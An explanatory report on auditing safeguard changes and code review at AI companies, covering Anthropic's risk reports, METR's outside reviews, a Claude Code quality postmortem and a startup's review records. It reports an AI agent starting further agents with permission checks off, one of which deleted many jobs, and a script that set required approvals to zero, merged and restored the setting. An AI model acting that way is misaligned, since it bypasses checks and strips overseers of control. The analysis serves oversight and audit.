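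The same commentary describes an incident with no evidence to examine. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions that nobody had revisited caused the agent to start further agents with permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Controls that now exist would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the checks. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it had no log of the employee's AI use and can't confirm this, even though it is investigating its own systems with full access to its staff. Without that log, an outside auditor couldn't confirm it either, however much access they had.

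### What outside reviewers get to see

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed parts of Anthropic's 2026 risk report with two very different levels of access. The first review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied only on the company's internal version of the report. The reviewers could judge whether the reasoning was coherent, but they could not check it against the underlying records. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after the company commented, but its conclusions stayed the same.

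Even with this limited access, an auditor can learn more than the public. According to the practitioner's commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company described specific weaknesses in its monitoring only in the unredacted version, so public readers could not weigh them. In the case of Ana's threshold, an auditor with similar access would receive a confidential memo about the company's review process but no pull requests, and would still depend on whoever chose what to put in the memo.

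The terms had changed by the time the review appeared. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, Anthropic announced that a team from METR had started to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic says it aims to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment and workspace, and access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions within categories agreed in advance, and it decides whether information falls into one of them.

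The first results of the deeper access appeared on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it redacted the details because they could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

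In October METR had to trust Anthropic's summary. Greater access in November let METR see much more for itself, but the public then had to trust METR. This is an improvement because METR has less reason than Anthropic to reach a reassuring conclusion, and a disclosed redaction at least tells readers that something is missing.

According to The Next Web, Anthropic also gave its model Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft risk report misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. The model's review, completed in 24 minutes, was largely favourable, but it called one section "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected that the company had fully redacted an especially informative incident. Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair. A model can search far more records than a visiting auditor, so it would be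 useful for checking whether a list of changes is complete. But Mythos 5 is Anthropic's own product and worked from records Anthropic gave it, a conflict of interest that the review acknowledged at the start.

None of METR's reviews was designed to test who approved changes to safeguards. Someone has to ask for such a test. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, has been able to request outside reviews of risk reports since April 2026, but it had not done so when The Next Web wrote about the August report.

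An evaluator with an employee's access could run the test quickly. They could pick a threshold from the log of what the servers loaded, find the commit, open the pull request, compare the approved version with the merged one, and ask the reviewer what he had considered. If the evaluator found no approval, Anthropic could not veto that finding. Whether the public saw the record would depend on the redaction categories and on what Anthropic decided falls into them.

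## Anthropic's 2026 postmortem, where reviewed changes still did harm

A change can be bad even when a company can prove that a second person approved it before release. After weeks of complaints that Claude Code, its AI programming agent, was getting worse, Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* on 23 April 2026. The postmortem traces the complaints to three changes, at least one of which had passed several reviews.

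### Three changes in six weeks

| Date | Change | Purpose | Result | Fixed or reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Lower default reasoning effort, from high to medium | Shorter waits | Users found Claude Code less intelligent | 7 April |
| 26 March | Deletion of old reasoning after an hour's inactivity | Cheaper and faster resumption | Claude became forgetful and repetitive | 10 April |
| 16 April | A system prompt instruction limiting length | Less wordy answers | Coding quality fell | 20 April |

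Reasoning effort controls how long the model thinks. Anthropic's tests had shown that medium effort gave slightly worse results but much shorter waits, and the company told users about the new default. It reversed the decision when users said they preferred better answers.

The second change contained a bug. Claude normally sees its earlier reasoning as it continues a task, and Anthropic meant to delete the old reasoning once, when a user came back after a break. Instead, Claude Code kept deleting reasoning at every later turn, so the model continued working without the reasons for its earlier choices. The change had passed "multiple human and automated code reviews", several kinds of automated tests and use by Anthropic's staff. Finding the cause took over a week, partly because two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce.

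The prompt instruction limited final answers to 100 words, unless the task needed more, and text between tool calls to 25 words. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks without seeing a drop in its evaluations. During the investigation, staff ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

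These were product changes, and Anthropic didn't intend any of them to strengthen or weaken a safeguard. The harm they did was to make help with programming worse. The case is still relevant to safeguards because companies also write protective instructions into system prompts, where a reviewer sees the same kind of short text change. A faulty safeguard may also take longer to find. Anthropic said users' reports helped it find these problems, but someone who gets an answer that a classifier should have blocked has little reason to complain. The longest of the three problems lasted about five weeks, while the gap in Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers on its human feedback platforms lasted eleven months.

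### What a reviewer needs in order to judge

"Ben approved the change" can mean that Ben merely clicked the button, that he examined the change first, or that he had the information he needed to judge it. GitHub's review object is good evidence that he clicked. Comments, questions and a plausible interval before the approval are weaker evidence that he examined anything. The review object has no field for the information he had.

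SecureReview is not designed to detect careless reviewers, but carelessness may not explain Anthropic's failures. The bug came from an interaction between Claude Code's handling of context and two other parts of Anthropic's systems, so a careful reviewer who saw only one repository could have missed it. Anthropic mentions testing the prompt instruction but not who reviewed it. A colleague could not have found a 3% drop by reading the instruction, however closely.

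Ana's threshold change has the same problem:

```
- blocking_threshold: 0.50
+ blocking_threshold: 0.80
```

Ben can read all of this in two seconds, but he can learn its effect only from tests. Suppose the company has a test set of 10,000 outputs, which staff have labelled as harmful or harmless:

| | Threshold 0.50 | Threshold 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs blocked, of 1,000 | 950 | 820 |
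| Harmless outputs blocked, of 9,000 | 180 | 40 |

The change probably looks worse on the test set than it would in live use, where harmful outputs are likely to be much rarer. On the test set, it lets through 130 more harmful outputs and blocks 140 fewer harmless ones. If one live output in 1,000 is harmful, then for every million outputs it lets through the same 130 extra harmful ones but blocks about 15,500 fewer harmless ones. Ben might approve that for insults and refuse it for instructions on making weapons. To decide, he needs the test results, the share of harmful outputs in live use and the kind of harm involved, none of which is in the text of the change.

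He also needs to know how small an effect the test could detect. Suppose a model solves 70% of 500 programming tasks, and the company runs the test once with the old prompt and once with the new one. If the runs are independent, the standard error of the difference between them is

```
√(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 0.029
```

or 2.9 percentage points, so a real drop of 3 points could easily pass for chance. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the company would need about 3,700 tasks per version, or fewer if it compared the prompts task by task. Anthropic didn't publish the size of its evaluations, so outsiders can't tell whether the earlier ones were too small or tested the wrong things.

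A fuller record of Ana's change would therefore include the evidence that the company gave Ben:

```
change              threshold 0.50 to 0.80
commit evaluated    d20c9f...
test set            version 14, 10,000 outputs
harmful blocked     950 to 820, of 1,000
harmless blocked    180 to 40, of 9,000
not tested          languages other than English
results shown       10:03
approved            Ben, 10:05
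```

The commit ID prevents Ana from attaching the results for a milder threshold to this request. The "not tested" line shows the limits of the results. With the right version of the test set, an auditor can repeat the evaluation and check the figures. The record establishes what Ben could have known at 10:05, though it can't prove that he read the figures.

### What Anthropic changed afterwards

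Anthropic promised to run a broad set of evaluations for each model on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep testing the effect of individual lines. It would put changes that might make the model less capable through a trial period and then release them gradually. More staff would use the exact public version of the product. Anthropic also wrote that it had built tools to make prompt changes "easier to review and audit", but it didn't describe them or say whether anyone outside the company would see the resulting records. One user quoted by InfoQ (2026) asked for something simpler: "At least tell users when the system prompt has changed."

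In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, an interview published in July (Willison, 2026), Thariq Shihipar said the system prompt has a code owner, and Cat Wu added that the owner must approve any pull request that changes it. An auditor could use that rule to check whether the reviewer was entitled to approve. Neither said whether the rule already applied in April. Wu also said the team doesn't have "complete confidence" that a given prompt change is an improvement. The team tests general ability first and is adding tests for behaviour that annoys users, such as stopping after two parts of a five-part job to ask whether to continue.

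### How people review changes written by agents

Better evidence helps only if reviewers look at it, and AI agents now give them far more to review. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by AI agents in public GitHub repositories, over about seven months of 2025. The study divided each person's reviews, in chronological order, into ten equal groups. Across the 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first group to 42.4% in the last, while comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

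One explanation is that reviewers got used to approving and looked less carefully, and another is that the agents' code improved. The agents' pull requests didn't get smaller. Reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general, because approval of people's pull requests in the same repositories fell over the same period. Yu and colleagues favour habituation, because reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But reviewers who found fewer faults because the code was better would also approve more and comment less. The researchers had no direct measure of code quality, and all four main agents received updates in 2025.

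In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents and found no recorded review on 61%. Of those with a review, 59% had reviews only from AI agents, 10% only from people and 31% from both, so at least one person reviewed about 16% of all the pull requests.

This figure alone overstates how much people neglect agents' work. In repositories where both agents and people opened pull requests, a person took part in reviewing 30% of the agents' and 31% of the people's. The reviewers' comments differed more clearly. On agents' pull requests, 26% of people's comments were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% on people's pull requests. Duma and colleagues counted comments such as "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me) as human review, so even that category is weak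 evidence of close reading.

Merge rates are even harder to interpret. Watanabe and colleagues studied 567 pull requests that developers made with Claude Code. Maintainers merged 83.8% of them, and 54.9% of those merged needed no further changes, according to *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026). These rates could reflect good code, light review or both.

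*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners. Most said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones, and they wanted a clearly accountable person behind each change. The survey measured stated attitudes, so it doesn't contradict the studies of what reviewers did.

### When an agent uses a person's account

Public repositories usually identify an agent by its account, but a company's records may not. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) covers twelve weeks of work at Bashi AI, a financial software startup where Manji is technical lead of a three-person engineering team. From 3 October 2026, all 263 merges into the main branch, excluding those by a bot that updates software packages, had a passing test and an approval from an account other than the author's. For 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval was one an AI agent had submitted through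 Manji's account.

Manji had made some of those decisions personally and left others to the agents, but kept no record of which. A person may therefore have decided on any of the 71 merges, but nobody can now establish who did. In 57 of them, the change itself also showed signs of an agent's work. On GitHub, an auditor would see two colleagues checking each other's code.

The agents could also change the rules through the same account, because it had administrator rights. On 29 September a script set the required number of approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the setting ten seconds later.

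GitHub also recorded conditional approvals as ordinary ones. An engineer at the startup approved two pull requests on the condition that someone fix a figure that would otherwise have passed as valid. Both merged without the fix. A reviewer who wants a condition met should request changes and approve only after they are made.

The startup's two other engineers said that review had mattered when they tested a change against something outside its text, such as real data or extreme values, but had added little when they only read the text. They are a small sample and not very independent, since they report to the researcher, but their answers fit what happened at Anthropic, where the failures appeared only in long-idle sessions and in a broader evaluation.

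### The case for counting an AI review

After the incident, Anthropic ran its AI reviewer on the pull requests that had caused the bug. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given the other repositories it needed for context, and Opus 4.6 did not. Opus 4.7 came out on 16 April, three weeks after the faulty change. One known bug is a small test, and Anthropic didn't report how often the reviewer raises false alarms. Still, the reviewer found a bug that several people had missed, and Anthropic has released stronger models since. The result also shows that a record of AI review is of little use in an audit unless it includes the model's version and the files the model could see.

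The volume of changes is a practical reason to count such reviews as approvals. Anthropic (2026) reported merging about 2,500 changes a day in May and more than 30,000 a day in September. At five minutes each, 30,000 reviews would take 2,500 hours, or the full working day of more than 300 people. Anthropic has also moved this code to its own version control system and built-in review tool, so an outside auditor can't rely on GitHub as an independent record of those approvals.

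AI reviewers can also examine every change with the same effort. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of Anthropic's pull requests receiving substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company introduced its AI reviewer. One comment was about a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken a service's authentication. Cloudflare uses up to seven specialised AI reviewers under a coordinating agent that approves clean code and blocks merges. It has run this system on tens of thousands of merge requests.

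The Claude Code team, whose code is in a separate repository, has gone further. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes a classifier that decides whether a change needs approval from zero, one or two people, although some files always require a person. The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one human involved, who can be the author. From June to September, merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team had to reverse fell by more than 40%. Wang calls whether a human read the code "an imprecise proxy" for what could go wrong and which check would catch it.

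This argument is strong for ordinary product code, but reversals are a poor measure for safeguards because a team reverses only the changes whose problems it notices.

### Why an AI reviewer is not a second person

An AI review can catch mistakes, but it can't provide two-person control. If Ana tells one agent to raise the threshold and another to review the result, she has still acted alone, and under SLSA neither agent counts as a trusted person. Adding more AI reviews doesn't change this. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) mentions a pull request that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. Such a history could look thorough without including a second person's decision.

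An AI reviewer may also miss the same faults as the author. Suppose a model misses 20% of the faults when checking its own work, and a reviewer also misses 20% of all faults. If their errors are independent, 4% of faults get past both. If the reviewer is the same model and misses exactly the same faults, 20% get through and the review catches nothing new. The real figure is probably in between, since even the same model can catch more on a fresh look with different instructions.

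paddo (2026), in *Claude Reviewing Claude*, a developer's blog post, points out that every AI reviewer in the Claude Code team's process is Claude, which also writes about 90% of the code. In paddo's own logs, a second model had reviewed 51 changes that Claude had already passed, and found a serious bug in 29 of them. These are one developer's records, and they don't separate the benefit of a different model from that of a second look. They are a good reason to use a different model for review, but that wouldn't create a second person either. People who review with AI help can inherit the problem too. One of the Bashi AI engineers had agents read the changes and draft the reviews, then checked their findings, and Manji notes that this kind of check may miss whatever the agents missed.

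AI review is better used as evidence for the human approver, alongside the evaluation results. Anthropic gives its customers similar advice. According to its training material, the AI reviewer's findings don't approve or block a pull request on their own, and branch protection still requires a code owner's approval.

GitHub lets each company decide whether approvals from automated tools count. In 2022 it added a setting to stop its automation service, GitHub Actions, from approving pull requests, but left such approvals counting by default to avoid disrupting existing workflows (GitHub, 2022). Every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve, but by default this doesn't count towards the required number of approvals. Administrators who turn on Copilot's approvals can limit them to particular files, so a company could let Copilot approve documentation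 but exclude the folders that contain the company's prompts and thresholds.

According to Manji, GitHub doesn't count the approval of the person who requested a change if GitHub's own coding agent wrote it. That rule can't help when an agent works through an employee's account. Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts, listing only people as code owners and requiring a code owner's approval, so that an agent can comment on a change but can't give that approval. The startup had not yet tried this when the study ended.
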